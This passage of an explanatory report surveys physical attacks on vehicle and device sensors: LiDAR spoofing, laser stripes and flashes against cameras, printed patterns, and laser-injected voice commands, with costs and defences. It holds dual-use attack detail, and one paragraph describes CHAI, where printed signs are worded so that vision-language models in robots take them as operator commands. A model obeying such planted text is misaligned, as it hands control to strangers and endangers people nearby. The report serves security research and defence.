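The VLP-16 was the only LiDAR tested in which the researchers could inject a shape of their choice. The VLP-32c, a Velodyne model only a year newer, prevented this because it fires two lasers at once. A false pulse reaches both detectors, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance. The Livox Horizon's 19,182 false points formed a cloud of noise in which the laboratory walls disappeared, so its high count doesn't mean that it is easier to deceive.

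Removal carried over to the newer LiDARs much better. The Helios had a low removal rate mainly because its field of view is unusually tall and the attack beam did not fill it. In the middle of that view, where cars and people appear, the rate was similar to that of the other models. In an outdoor test, the flood kept Apollo's software from detecting five real vehicles for more than ten seconds.

The OS1-32 resisted the attack because it uses an uncommon wavelength, and Sato and colleagues could not buy a sufficiently powerful laser at that wavelength. The attack did affect the few points it reached, which covered less than one degree. This protection would weaken if more manufacturers chose the same wavelength and the lasers became common. The Intel L515 uses a similar wavelength, but it has no filter to exclude other light, so the standard laser worked on it.

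### What random timing stops

A LiDAR with timing randomisation waits a slightly different time before each pulse. Shin and colleagues recommended this in 2017 as the most cost-effective protection against false points closer than the attacker, who must predict when each pulse will fire to create them. If the prediction is wrong by 10 nanoseconds, the false point moves by 1.5 metres. Since the error differs from pulse to pulse, the points meant to form the flat rear of a false car are spread over a depth of several metres.

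Sato's team measured how much the intervals varied in five LiDARs and simulated the effect on detection software. Five networks detected the false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases without randomisation, but randomisation cut the attack's average success rates to between 16 and 34 percent.

These simulations may overstate how well the defence works. For the Helios, Sato and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds in the firing interval. The usual distance formula, which they also use, converts this to 0.75 metres, but they list 1.5 metres and used that figure in the simulation. The standard deviations they give for the other four LiDARs are also about twice what the measured intervals imply. The false cars in the simulation were therefore probably more blurred than they would be in reality. Any effect on the results almost certainly favoured the defence, but its size is unclear.

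The results also depend heavily on the software. One network, trained on the public nuScenes dataset, detected the false car every time, regardless of the randomisation. The version used in Apollo, which has the same design but different training data, detected it in 10 percent of cases on average. The nuScenes version reports a car even when only ten of its points remain, so it is good at finding partly hidden vehicles and hard to fool with a removal attack, but very prone to reporting cars that aren't there.

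Random timing does little against the flood of unsynchronised pulses, because that attack does not depend on predicting when the LiDAR fires. Random timing helps somewhat in simulations of single frames. But in a simulated drive towards a stopped car, the flood caused a collision about as reliably with the Helios, which randomises its timing, as with the old VLP-16.

### Fingerprints, and why they stay simple

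Pulse fingerprinting adds a recognisable pattern to a LiDAR's pulses so that the sensor can reject echoes without it. The Hesai XT32 sends its pulses in pairs, and it appears to vary the gap between them and accept only echoes with the same gap. Researchers inferred this from measurements of the light, because Hesai has not documented the method.

The unsynchronised flood removed only 2 percent of the XT32's points, those for which two false pulses happened to arrive with the right gap between them. In ten trials of the simulated drive with the XT32, the vehicle never hit the stopped car. With the Helios, it hit the car in all ten trials when the attack began 20 metres away.

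Fingerprinting looked much weaker against injection. Sato and colleagues calculated that if an attacker could get about 100 points of a false car past the check, the attack's success rate would fall by only 3 percent on average. This assumes the attacker could place those points exactly where he wanted them. Nobody had done so on an XT32, where the false points landed at random.

A later team with many of the same members found a way past the check. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, start from the observation that a LiDAR must tolerate small errors in the gap. If it accepts gaps that are wrong by up to *a*, and the false pulses arrive at a spacing of *b*, the chance that a pair of them passes is roughly:

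*p* = min(1, *a* / *b*)

When the spacing between false pulses is twenty times the tolerance, 5 percent of the measurements fail, and all of them fail when the spacing equals the tolerance. Heat makes such close spacing difficult, because a laser that fires so often gets hot and loses power, which leaves the false pulses weaker than the real echoes.

The solution was to fire the laser only while the LiDAR is facing the object to be hidden, which the device works out by detecting the LiDAR's rotation. This can leave the laser idle for 97 percent of the time. In the laboratory, the method removed 96 percent of the XT32's points within a sector 20 degrees wide, and all the points of another fingerprinting LiDAR, the Hesai AT128. Outdoors, Apollo's software failed to detect a real car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98 percent of cases over 15 seconds. A third model, the Livox Mid-360, had such a wide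 tolerance that the ordinary flood of pulses was enough.

This requires the attacker to have equipment that receives the LiDAR's light and to estimate when the LiDAR will face the target, although he doesn't need to predict each pulse. Before fingerprinting, the attack required almost no information.

A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to imitate, but eye-safety regulations limit how much laser power a LiDAR may emit in a given time. If it uses *N* pulses for each measurement instead of one, each pulse can have only 1/*N* of the power, and the range shrinks by a factor of about √*N*. A LiDAR that reaches 200 metres with one pulse would reach about 100 metres with four. The extra pulses also take time. Some manufacturers already use a longer wavelength that the human eye tolerates better, which allows more power. Sato and colleagues did not test any of those LiDARs, nor the ones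 that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis.

Random timing has no such drawbacks, so they recommend it for all future LiDARs. Manufacturers originally introduced both features to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. Preventing accidental interference is much easier than stopping an attacker who has studied the product, which may explain why the variation is often so small.

### A car passing at 60 kilometres per hour

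All the attacks on the nine LiDARs took place within 10 metres of a stationary sensor. Shin and colleagues had already identified aiming as one of the main obstacles to a real attack. A one-degree error moves the beam about 1.7 metres at 100 metres, so it would miss the LiDAR.

Earlier systems used an ordinary camera and image recognition to find the LiDAR. When Sato and colleagues tested this approach for their roadside device, it worked at 5 metres but failed at 10, because the LiDAR was too small in the picture. They switched to an infrared camera, on which the LiDAR's own laser light shows up as a bright spot. A LiDAR has to emit light to measure anything, so it cannot avoid being detected this way. A neural network finds the spot, a filter estimates its position when the camera misses it, and a motor turns the lasers to follow. The beams are 60 centimetres wide, so the aim can be slightly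 off.

The team set up the device 2 metres from the lane on a private road. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the device, and a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards them. The attack started when the car was about 110 metres from the device. With a Livox Horizon on the roof and the car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, the detection software missed the pedestrian in every frame recorded between 70 and 30 metres from him, and in 96 percent of those between 30 and 20 metres. Without the attack, it detected him in every frame between 40 and 20 metres.

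At 60 kilometres per hour, the braking distance is 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a vehicle that first detects a pedestrian at that distance cannot stop in time. The device had to stay on target for the three seconds the vehicle took to go from 70 to 20 metres away. Higher speeds did not make the attack noticeably less effective. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the road was straight and flat and the team knew the height of the LiDAR, so the motor had to turn only sideways.

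The Livox Horizon randomises its timing but has no fingerprinting. The attack was less effective in the same experiment with the AT128, which has fingerprinting. It had no measurable effect between 30 and 20 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian in 50 percent of frames during the attack and 51 percent without it. Between 50 and 40 metres, the software missed him in every frame during the attack, compared with 30 percent without it. Sato's team blames the attack's failures on its receiver, which often did not catch the LiDAR's light.

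The car did not drive itself in any of these runs. The team tested automated driving only on a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, with the older VLP-32c as its LiDAR. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but during the attack it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. In another test, at up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped in front of a ghost wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The test site limited the team to these low speeds, but Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the same would happen to a fast automated vehicle.

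Corrupted points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many automated vehicles locate themselves by matching the LiDAR's point cloud to a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025), named after simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), scores locations by how easily spoofing would disrupt this matching, and the attacker uses the scores to choose a position. In experiments with ground vehicles, it caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three localisation programs. The attack requires a survey of the route as well as a laser.

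### Malware that waits for a flash of light

Aiming is no longer difficult if the attacker has already compromised the LiDAR. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) put malware inside a LiDAR. The malware stayed inactive until it received a certain light signal, then added false points to the point cloud or deleted real ones before the data left the sensor.

The trigger uses an ordinary function of the LiDAR. Many models record the two strongest echoes of each pulse, so they can detect both the edge of one object and another object behind it. A handheld light source produces extra echoes in a pattern that activates the malware. The light only has to deliver this short message, so precise aim and exact timing don't matter. In a spoofing attack, it would have to produce every false point for as long as the effect should last. The trigger worked from 300 feet (about 90 metres),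 from the roadside as a vehicle passed at 35 miles per hour, and indoors by reflection off walls and ceilings.

Hallyburton and Pajic also tried it from about 100 feet away on a tactical autonomous vehicle running its normal driving software. They caused an emergency stop, made the vehicle abandon its mission, and made it hit an obstacle that the malware had deleted from the data. The vehicle's cameras were working but did not prevent the collision.

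The handheld device is a modified commodity light source, but it is useless without the malware, so its price is only part of the cost of the attack. Hallyburton and Pajic developed their malware in a closed test environment with technical support from the manufacturer. An actual attacker would have to compromise a supplier, a firmware update or a maintenance procedure. A state or a corrupt supplier might well manage this, but an attacker with 60 dollars would not. Hallyburton and Pajic argue that such a compromise is feasible, since outsiders seldom inspect the software in a LiDAR, and that a single manipulated firmware image could spread to an entire fleet. Their experiments start with the malware already in place, so they don't show that someone could install it, or for how much.

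### Where the money went

The roadside device that tracked the car at 60 kilometres per hour is the best guide to what an attack from outside now costs, because Sato and colleagues published the prices of its components, all of which are available off the shelf.

| Part of the roadside system | Price in dollars |
|---|---|
| Lasers, their driving electronics and lenses | 1,100 |
| Finding and following the LiDAR (including 70 for the infrared camera and 270 for the motor) | 700 |
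| Receiver for the LiDAR's pulses | 36 |
| Other parts | 500 |
| Function generator | 6,700 |
| Power supplies | 3,000 |
| Laptop | 1,700 |

Sato's team published a total of 2,300 dollars, which covers only the first four rows. The last three rows give prices for the bench equipment and the computer, which the device needed to run. All seven rows add up to about 13,700 dollars, six times the published total and more than 200 times the 60 dollars of 2015.

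The team chose the expensive function generator because it made different settings easy to try, and states that a device costing 200 to 400 dollars could replace it "with a certain level of engineering efforts". That would reduce the total to roughly 7,300 dollars, or 5,600 for someone who already owns a suitable laptop. The replacement would save money but require more skill, a trade-off Petit also described with the Arduino. The team does not report testing it.

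The laser accounts for very little of the cost. Petit's cost 43.25 dollars, and the one Shin and colleagues used in 2017 cost about 16. The roadside device contains two at 36 dollars each, which together make up half a percent of its total cost. Even in 2017, the electronics that drove the laser cost about 300 dollars, nearly twenty times as much as the laser.

Nothing moved in Petit's experiment, so it had no equivalent of the infrared camera, the motor and the rest of the aiming system. At 700 dollars, these parts are not the most expensive in the table, but the price excludes most of what was needed to make them work. Nine researchers at two universities contributed to the project and published two preliminary papers along the way. They had to find out that tracking the LiDAR's own light worked best, collect and label hundreds of images to train the neural network, and make the camera,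 software and motor work together quickly enough. They also needed LiDARs to practise on and a private road. Anyone repeating the attack could skip some of this work, because the researchers describe the design and offer further hardware details on their websites.

An attacker with an easier target could leave out much of the system. A delivery robot waiting at a kerb doesn't have to be tracked, and the unsynchronised flood doesn't require a receiver. Shin and colleagues suggested driving ahead of the target at the same speed, so that the LiDAR hardly moves relative to the laser. Against a car approaching a roadside device, leaving out parts quickly weakens the attack. When Sato and colleagues used one laser instead of two at 60 kilometres per hour, the share of the pedestrian's points they removed between 30 and 20 metres fell from 97 percent to about 62 percent. They had to remove about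 95 percent to make the software miss the pedestrian completely.

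## Attacks on cameras with pulsed light, printed patterns and tape

Cameras work on a much slower timescale than LiDAR, where an attacker must time pulses to within nanoseconds to place a false object in the data. For years, attackers who aimed a light at a camera's lens mostly just blinded it, as Petit's team did with a laser pointer, and blinding is easy to detect. Newer attacks use pulsed light to alter part of the picture, or to make the camera's own image processing spoil it. Others need only a printed pattern. The parts are often cheap, and a hobby microcontroller can handle the timing. The main difficulty is finding a disturbance that causes the intended error, which can take expertise, computing and a copy of the target camera.

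### Stripes from a rolling shutter

Most cameras in phones and vehicles have a rolling shutter, which captures an image row by row instead of all at once. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each with 1,080 rows, spends about 31 microseconds reading each row if it spreads the readout evenly over a thirtieth of a second. A very brief flash from a lamp brightens only the rows that the camera is exposing at that moment, leaving a bright stripe across the picture. Dimmed LED lamps, which flicker too fast for people to notice, sometimes cause such stripes by accident.

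Cheap electronics can work at these timescales. An attacker can be off by 300 microseconds and still place a stripe within ten rows of its target, and an Arduino's clock ticks 500 times in the time the camera spends on one row. Placing a LiDAR point within 15 centimetres requires accuracy to one nanosecond, a tolerance 300,000 times smaller, and the Arduino's clock is too coarse for that.

The height of the stripe depends on the camera as well as the flash, because neighbouring rows begin their exposures one after another but overlap in time. The number of rows *N* that a flash affects is roughly:

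*N* = (*E* + *F*) / *R*

Here *E* is the exposure time of each row, *F* is the length of the flash, and *R* is the interval between rows. Fine stripes require good light, because a flash affects more rows when the exposure is longer. In the example, a camera in bright sun might expose each row for 32 microseconds, so a very short flash affects only one or two rows. Under cloud, with an exposure of 200 microseconds, it affects six or seven. At night the exposure might last a sixtieth of a second, and even the shortest flash brightens half the picture.

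In *They See Me Rollin’*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) produced such stripes with off-the-shelf hardware that cost less than 90 dollars. That price includes the Raspberry Pi that switched the laser on and off, whereas the 60-dollar price from 2015 left out the timing hardware. They pointed eight cameras, including a webcam, a Google Nest and an iPhone 7, at a printed picture of a busy junction. Stripes appeared in the images from all seven cameras with a rolling shutter, but not in those from the eighth, which had a global shutter that exposes all rows at once.

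Köhler and colleagues simulated the effect on object detection by recording stripes with a surveillance camera and laying them over frames from 75 driving and surveillance videos. At the longest exposure they tested, the stripes hid up to 90 percent of the objects that SSD, a fast detection network, had found in the original frames. For Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate network, the maximum was 65 percent. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 75 percent rather than 90. An object counted as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box by more than half, so the totals may include objects that the network still detected but located inaccurately. The simulation left out the camera's automatic exposure and focus, which might react to a real laser.

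Stripes are harder to detect than blinding. In one comparison, a check for sudden changes between frames caught every blinding attack but only 6.55 percent of the stripe attacks. A few extra layers in the detection network correctly sorted about 99 percent of frames into those with and without stripes, and added almost no computing time. These layers were trained and tested on stripes from the same camera, so the result may not hold for other cameras. A global shutter would prevent stripes but not blinding, and it makes the sensor more expensive.

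A camera emits no pulses that an attacker could time his light to. If he also can't see the camera's picture, he doesn't know which row it is exposing, so his stripes land at random heights. Random stripes are enough to make detection unreliable, but altering how one particular object appears takes more preparation.

### Turning a red light green

A traffic light is a promising target for a stripe because its meaning depends entirely on its colour. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, used a green laser to make recognition software report a red light as green, and a red laser to do the reverse.

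The software first finds the traffic light in the picture and then classifies its colour. A stripe that crossed only part of the light often kept the software from finding it. A vehicle whose map shows a traffic light at that junction could then detect that it is missing and slow down. When the stripe covered the entire light, the software still found it almost as reliably as without the stripe, but classified its colour from a tinted image.

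The brightness of the stripe also mattered, so Yan and colleagues built a computer model of how a laser appears in a camera's picture. They used it to add stripes to 498 traffic lights in public driving images and tried 49 combinations of brightness on each. With the best combination for each light, Baidu Apollo's software misread 18.2 percent of the red lights as green and 34.4 percent of the green lights as red. With the best single combination for all lights, the rates were 14.5 and 26.8 percent. An attacker could therefore skip much of the work of tuning the laser to each light, which raised the rates by only about 4 and 8 percentage points.

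The table compares these simulations with tests that used real lasers.

| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes, best brightness for each light | 18.2% | 34.4% |
| Real laser, nothing moving, average of five cameras | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Real laser, nothing moving, most vulnerable camera | 30% | 86.25% |
| Laser at the roadside, car moving 40 to 80 metres away | 42.1% | 18% |

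The maximum success rates in the abstract, 30 and 86.25 percent, come from stationary tests on a rooftop with one camera, a model that the researchers believe Tesla used. They do not describe the attacks on a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, which the abstract mentions in the next sentence. The traffic light in the stationary tests also had lamps half the normal diameter, so the researchers count each distance to it as double.

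For the roadside test, one researcher aimed the laser by hand through a telescope on a tripod while another drove the car at up to 20 kilometres per hour. The laser stayed on the camera in 77 of 88 runs, or 87.5 percent (the researchers report 89.8). The software misread red as green in 16 of 38 runs and green as red in 9 of 50, although red-to-green attacks had been harder in every other test. Yan's team blames unsteady aim for the low overall rate, but that doesn't explain why red-to-green attacks succeeded more often here. The samples are small, and each run contained many frames, so a run's result isn't directly comparable with one from a stationary scene.

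To see how a vehicle might react, Yan's team replayed the most successful recordings to Apollo in a driving simulator. The simulated car began to brake or move within half a second of a change in colour. In some cases it ran a red light and hit other traffic, or stopped in the middle of the junction. The false colour lasted more than a second in the best recordings, but the team made those with the laser inside the car, so nobody had to aim it at a moving lens.

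The attacker needs to know the camera's frame rate to keep the stripe at a steady height, but he cannot choose that height precisely. He can instead let the stripe drift slowly down the picture until it crosses the traffic light, which it might cover for a few seconds. Small timing errors matter little. If a camera specified at 30 frames per second actually runs at 30.0025, the stripe in the earlier example drifts by fewer than three rows a second.

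The equipment included a signal generator, a power supply, a telescope and a laser at least a hundred times as strong as the 5-milliwatt pointer used in 2015. A beam that strong can injure the eyes of people in the car. The extra power made aiming easier because the researchers could spread the beam into a wide spot and still get enough light into the lens.

Yan's team proposed two changes to the shutter. The camera could read its rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe over the whole picture, or it could start each frame at a random row, which would shift the stripe's position from frame to frame. Both changes would have to be built into the image sensor.

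### A printed patch that waits for a laser

An adversarial patch is a printed image optimised to mislead a neural network. It costs little to print and needs no power, but it affects every vehicle whose software is vulnerable, so someone is likely to notice it before the intended victim arrives. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch that works only when a laser stripe crosses it in the victim's camera image. The patch can then make the software miss a stop sign, detect one that isn't there, or misidentify an object.

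A computer must design the patch to mislead the network when the stripe is present and do nothing when it is absent. The stripe varies with the laser's power, distance and angle, and with how light scatters inside the lens. Liu and colleagues therefore alternated between improving the patch and improving the laser conditions, and used recordings of real stripes instead of idealised ones.

In their digital tests, this computation raised the attack's average success rate. An earlier method that optimised only the patch succeeded in 15.2 percent of cases. Optimising the patch and the laser conditions together raised this to 41.8 percent, and using realistic stripes raised it to 94.4 percent. The printed patch cost the same in all three cases. The team needed a copy of the target camera to record the stripes, and detailed knowledge of the detection network to optimise the patch. They made 36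 different patches for tests with four cameras and three networks.

In road tests, the laser stood 50 metres from a car that drove towards the patch at 5 kilometres per hour. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.9 percent for hiding objects and creating false ones, calculated from the best 50 consecutive frames (1.7 seconds) of each recording. Over the best 150 frames (five seconds), hiding still succeeded in about 98 percent of frames, but the success rate for creating false objects dropped from 83 to 44 percent. A planning system that waits for several consistent detections would probably ignore many of these false objects.

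Higher speeds also weakened the attack. The success rate for hiding objects fell from 100 percent at 10 kilometres per hour to 84 percent at 50, and the rate for creating them fell from 85 to 52 percent, mainly because aiming became harder. These rates cover only the last 15 metres before the patch, because the patch appeared too small in the picture from farther away. A car approaching a real stop sign at 50 kilometres per hour would normally have begun to brake by then. The experiment does not show whether failing to detect the sign from that point would make the car drive on.

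Patches designed to create false objects on one network seldom worked on another. Their success rates were between 0 and 26 percent, except between two closely related networks. Hiding a stop sign worked on other networks in 68 to 100 percent of the best frames. Liu's team suggests that the green laser light disrupts the red of the sign. If so, an attacker who only wants to hide a stop sign might need less design work.

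Existing patch detectors recognised the activated patch in at least 99 percent of cases, but the inactive one in less than 5 percent. Inspecting roadside images in advance would therefore probably not reveal the patch. The detectors can recognise it while the car is driving, but Liu and colleagues consider the methods too slow for real-time use.

### How extra light can darken a picture

Rolling Colors and L-HAWK each aim to cause a particular error in recognition software. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, published in September 2026, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues describe an attack on an earlier stage, when the camera combines several exposures into one picture. They call it FLASH, for "Fusion-Level Attack by Saturating HDR".

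A street at night contains both glaring headlights and dark pavement, and no single exposure captures both well. Many cameras therefore use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, taking several pictures in quick succession. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in shadows. The camera aligns the pictures and combines them, on the assumption that the light stayed the same throughout.

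In one common method, the software divides the light recorded in each exposure by the exposure time. This gives a brightness estimate *B* for every pixel. It then takes a weighted average over the exposures:

brightness = (*w*₁*B*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂ + *w*₃*B*₃) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

Suppose a dark piece of road has a brightness of 10 in all three exposures, and the weights are equal, so the average is 10. If a flash during the long exposure raises its estimate to 100, the average rises to 40, and the software treats the scene as four times as bright as it is. Tone mapping, the next stage, compresses the brightness values to fit a screen and can then make the final picture much too dark.

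A flash can also completely overexpose the long exposure. The software may then discard it and rely on the short exposures, which recorded almost nothing in the shadows, so the dark parts of the scene turn black.

The attacker doesn't need to time the flashes exactly, because the exposures differ so much in length. In one commercial sensor design, they last 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The longest is more than 60 times as long as the shortest, so a flash at a random moment is far more likely to fall within it. A regular series of flashes will often reach the exposures unequally, no matter when it starts. The attacker also doesn't need to know how the camera combines its pictures. The flash rate still matters, and Domeke and colleagues chose one that fits several common frame rates so that roughly the same pattern would repeat from picture to picture.

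### Eight cameras, with different results

The researchers tested FLASH on seven cameras indoors and on an eighth in a parked car. For the indoor tests, they placed a flashing light 2 metres from the camera in low light and pointed it straight at the lens. The two controls were a steady light of the same measured brightness and a light that flashed at random rates. A frame counted as extremely darkened if it was at least 80 percent less bright than the corresponding frame in the control.

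| Camera | Extreme darkening compared with steady light | Extreme darkening compared with random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Picture repeatedly goes dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Occasional dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Picture becomes brighter |
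| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than with steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Loss of contrast in some areas |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

Half of the iPhone's frames (50.0 percent) were extremely dark compared with those taken under a steady bright light, though not necessarily compared with an ordinary picture of the same scene. Compared with steady light, the median frame was more than three times as bright. The phone evidently alternated between overly bright and nearly black frames, which could be as damaging to tracking software as constant darkness.

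On the Wyze, a battery-powered security camera, FLASH made the picture only about 20 percent darker than it was in the dim room with no added light. The median brightness was 9.0 under FLASH, 11.2 with no added light and 68.2 with steady light. Even so, the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials, and in none of the ten trials with each of the other lights.

The last camera in the table, the Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, took single exposures, so its results help check whether HDR is responsible. Between 27 and 30 percent of its frames still lost at least half their brightness, so flashing light can evidently disturb a camera without HDR too. Extreme darkening was much more common on the iPhone and the Wyze, which fits the explanation that combining exposures causes it. But manufacturers don't reveal how their cameras combine exposures, so the researchers had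 to infer the cause from the final pictures.

Ambient light severely limits the attack. On the iPhone, the median brightness changed by 60 units in darkness but by only 6 units at 27 lux, which is dimmer than most living rooms. Moving the light from 2 to 8 metres away also reduced the change by about four-fifths, and turning the light 30 degrees to the side reduced it by three-quarters.

Simulations gave similar results. A powerful flashlight 4 metres from the camera reduced the brightness by 55 percent at night, but changed it by only about 2 percent during the day. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. FLASH therefore suits short range at night, whereas fine rolling-shutter stripes require daylight, and a laser can produce them from much farther away.

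FLASH is cheaper to replicate than L-HAWK because it uses a bright commercial light that can flash at a chosen rate and needs no neural network, camera model or custom-made pattern. But the attacker has little control over the result. The same light blacked out one camera's picture, brightened another's and reduced contrast in parts of a third's.

### A parked car running OpenPilot

For the eighth camera, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot from behind a car's windscreen. The car stayed parked outdoors. The flashing light was 3 metres in front of the camera, at a height of 1.5 metres, and pointed straight at it.

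OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road ahead was clear and a red one when the researchers placed an object there. Under FLASH, it displayed neither path. In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames. In the worst frame, the contrast between the cone and its background fell by 90.8 percent.

Other objects did not fade in this way. The area around a pedestrian became brighter in every frame, and contrast with the background increased. In those frames, the problem was glare and a dark band across part of the picture. Even the cone was brighter than normal in the median frame.

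The missing path is the most worrying result, but its cause is uncertain. The only control in this test was a switched-off light, so an ordinary bright lamp 3 metres from the camera might also have made the path disappear. The researchers could not see OpenPilot's internal decisions, and they do not claim that it failed to detect the objects. The car was also parked, so the test does not show whether the software would brake, continue or hand control back to the driver.

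A moving car would also make the attack harder to sustain. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car goes from 10 metres away to 3 metres away in half a second. An attacker could get more time by standing near a junction where cars wait or by driving just ahead of the target, but the experiments did not include either setup.

### Discarding the bad exposure

The attack depends on a mismatch between exposures, which a camera could check for before combining them. Domeke's team tested a filter that compares each exposure's brightness with a normal or recent value. If one exposure differs too much, the filter leaves it out and builds the picture from the others.

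The filter found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the median error in brightness from 60 to 13 percent. Some error is still expected because the picture now lacks the exposure with the most detail in the shadows.

These tests favoured the filter, though, because they always used three exposures and the simulated attack always corrupted the longest. A real attack might affect two exposures, and the filter might classify passing headlights as an attack. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera running at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds for each. The researchers had not optimised it for speed, and a version built into the camera's image processor could be much faster.

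Some cameras avoid the problem by measuring bright and dark areas at the same time, for example with two light-sensitive elements of different sizes in each pixel. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to transfer directly to such sensors. Buying a different sensor is easier for the designer of a new vehicle than for the owner of an existing one, who may not be able to switch HDR off either.

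### Patterns that change distance

Some attacks on cameras don't depend on pulsed light at all. A stereo camera, for example, measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The distance *Z* is:

*Z* = *f* × *b* / *s*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, *b* is the gap between the lenses, and *s* is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 12 centimetres, an object 7 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

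The method works only if the software matches the right points. Suppose the object carries identical vertical stripes that repeat every 8 pixels in the picture. A stripe in the left picture then matches both the correct stripe in the right picture and that stripe's neighbours. The software can therefore choose the wrong stripe even when the object is still and the picture is sharp. Matching the neighbour on one side gives a shift of 4 pixels and a calculated distance of 21 metres, while matching the one on the other side gives 20 pixels and 4.2 metres.

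Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that attackers can control such errors with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer than they were. Three neural networks that estimate depth had a similar weakness, so replacing the older matching software with a neural network would not necessarily help. They also tested a program that combines stereo images with LiDAR.

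A vehicle may stop for no reason if an obstacle seems closer than it is, or brake too late if the obstacle seems farther away. In a real driving setting, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated driving system. In simulations, the attack was feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues designed the patterns without machine learning. An ordinary printer could produce similar stripes for a few cents, but an attacker would need some way to reveal and hide them to show them for exactly half a second. He must also choose a pattern that produces the desired shift, which depends on the camera's geometry and the distance at which the vehicle will see the pattern. He can calculate much of this from published specifications, so the design takes less work than an L-HAWK patch. Bhupathiraju's team reports that existing defences were ineffective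 and proposes one that uses the matching software's similarity scores to find and suppress suspicious distances.

### Tape, stickers and printed instructions

Tape is cheaper still, and its effect depends on where it is placed. A piece stuck over a lens blurs or dims part of the picture. A sticker with a suitable pattern can add a misleading pattern to every image, as researchers did in earlier work mentioned by Yan and colleagues. Both methods require touching the camera, so the hard part is getting access without being caught. Tape on a traffic sign avoids this problem, and researchers have used it to make commercial cars misread speed limits.

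A printed message can also serve as the attack. Some experimental robots and vehicles use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to interpret their surroundings and choose what to do. Such a model may read words on a sign and treat them as an instruction from its operator. CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", exploits this with signs placed in the robot's view. The sign needs no electronics, and the attacker doesn't have to synchronise anything with the camera. A casual phrase may not work, so CHAI uses a computer search to find effective wording, which anyone with a printer can then copy.

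## Attacks on microphones, motion sensors, radar and satellite positioning

Light can deceive LiDARs and cameras, which are designed to detect it. Cheap parts can also deceive microphones, motion sensors, satellite receivers and radars, sometimes through an effect that the sensor's designers never intended. These attacks vary much more in range than in price. An ultrasonic attack with less than 3 dollars' worth of added parts worked across 27 centimetres, while a 223-dollar radio could mislead a satellite receiver 40 metres away. Sound and radio waves weaken as they spread, so a distant attacker needs either a powerful source or a target sensor that responds to very faint signals.

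### Speech carried by a laser beam

Smart speakers and most phones have MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems) microphones, whose moving parts fit inside a chip-sized package. Sound bends a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, and a small amplifier chip converts the movement into a voltage.

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues found in *Light Commands* (2020) that light can also produce such a voltage. They recorded a spoken command, varied a laser's brightness to match the sound wave, and aimed the beam at the hole where sound enters the microphone. The voice assistant then received the command as if someone had said it aloud.

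To find out why microphones respond to laser light, researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. Less than 0.1 milliwatts of light on the amplifier chip overloaded the output, because light causes a current in the chip's transistors. Covering the chip with opaque resin stopped this. The microphone still responded when the laser hit the membrane, probably because the light made it vibrate.

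The researchers tried four commands on 17 speakers, phones and other devices. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognised every command three times in a row. From 30 centimetres away, the laser power needed ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home speaker to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung Galaxy S9 phone. At 5 milliwatts, the legal limit for consumer laser pointers in the United States, two speakers still responded from the far end of a 110-metre corridor. The phones had a maximum range of only 5 to 10 metres, even at 60 milliwatts. Lasers that powerful are easy to buy, though. Some pointers the team ordered online were labelled 5 milliwatts but emitted as much as 1 watt.

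A laser beam stays narrow, so it works at long range but is hard to aim. In one test at night, the team aimed a 5-milliwatt laser from a bell tower at a Google Home on a window sill 75 metres away. The command got through a closed double-glazed window, although wind made the beam wobble. The team needed a telescope to find the microphone, a telephoto lens to focus the beam, and a geared tripod head to aim it. A modified flashlight with a wide beam didn't need precise aim, but it used 1 watt and reached only about 10 metres.

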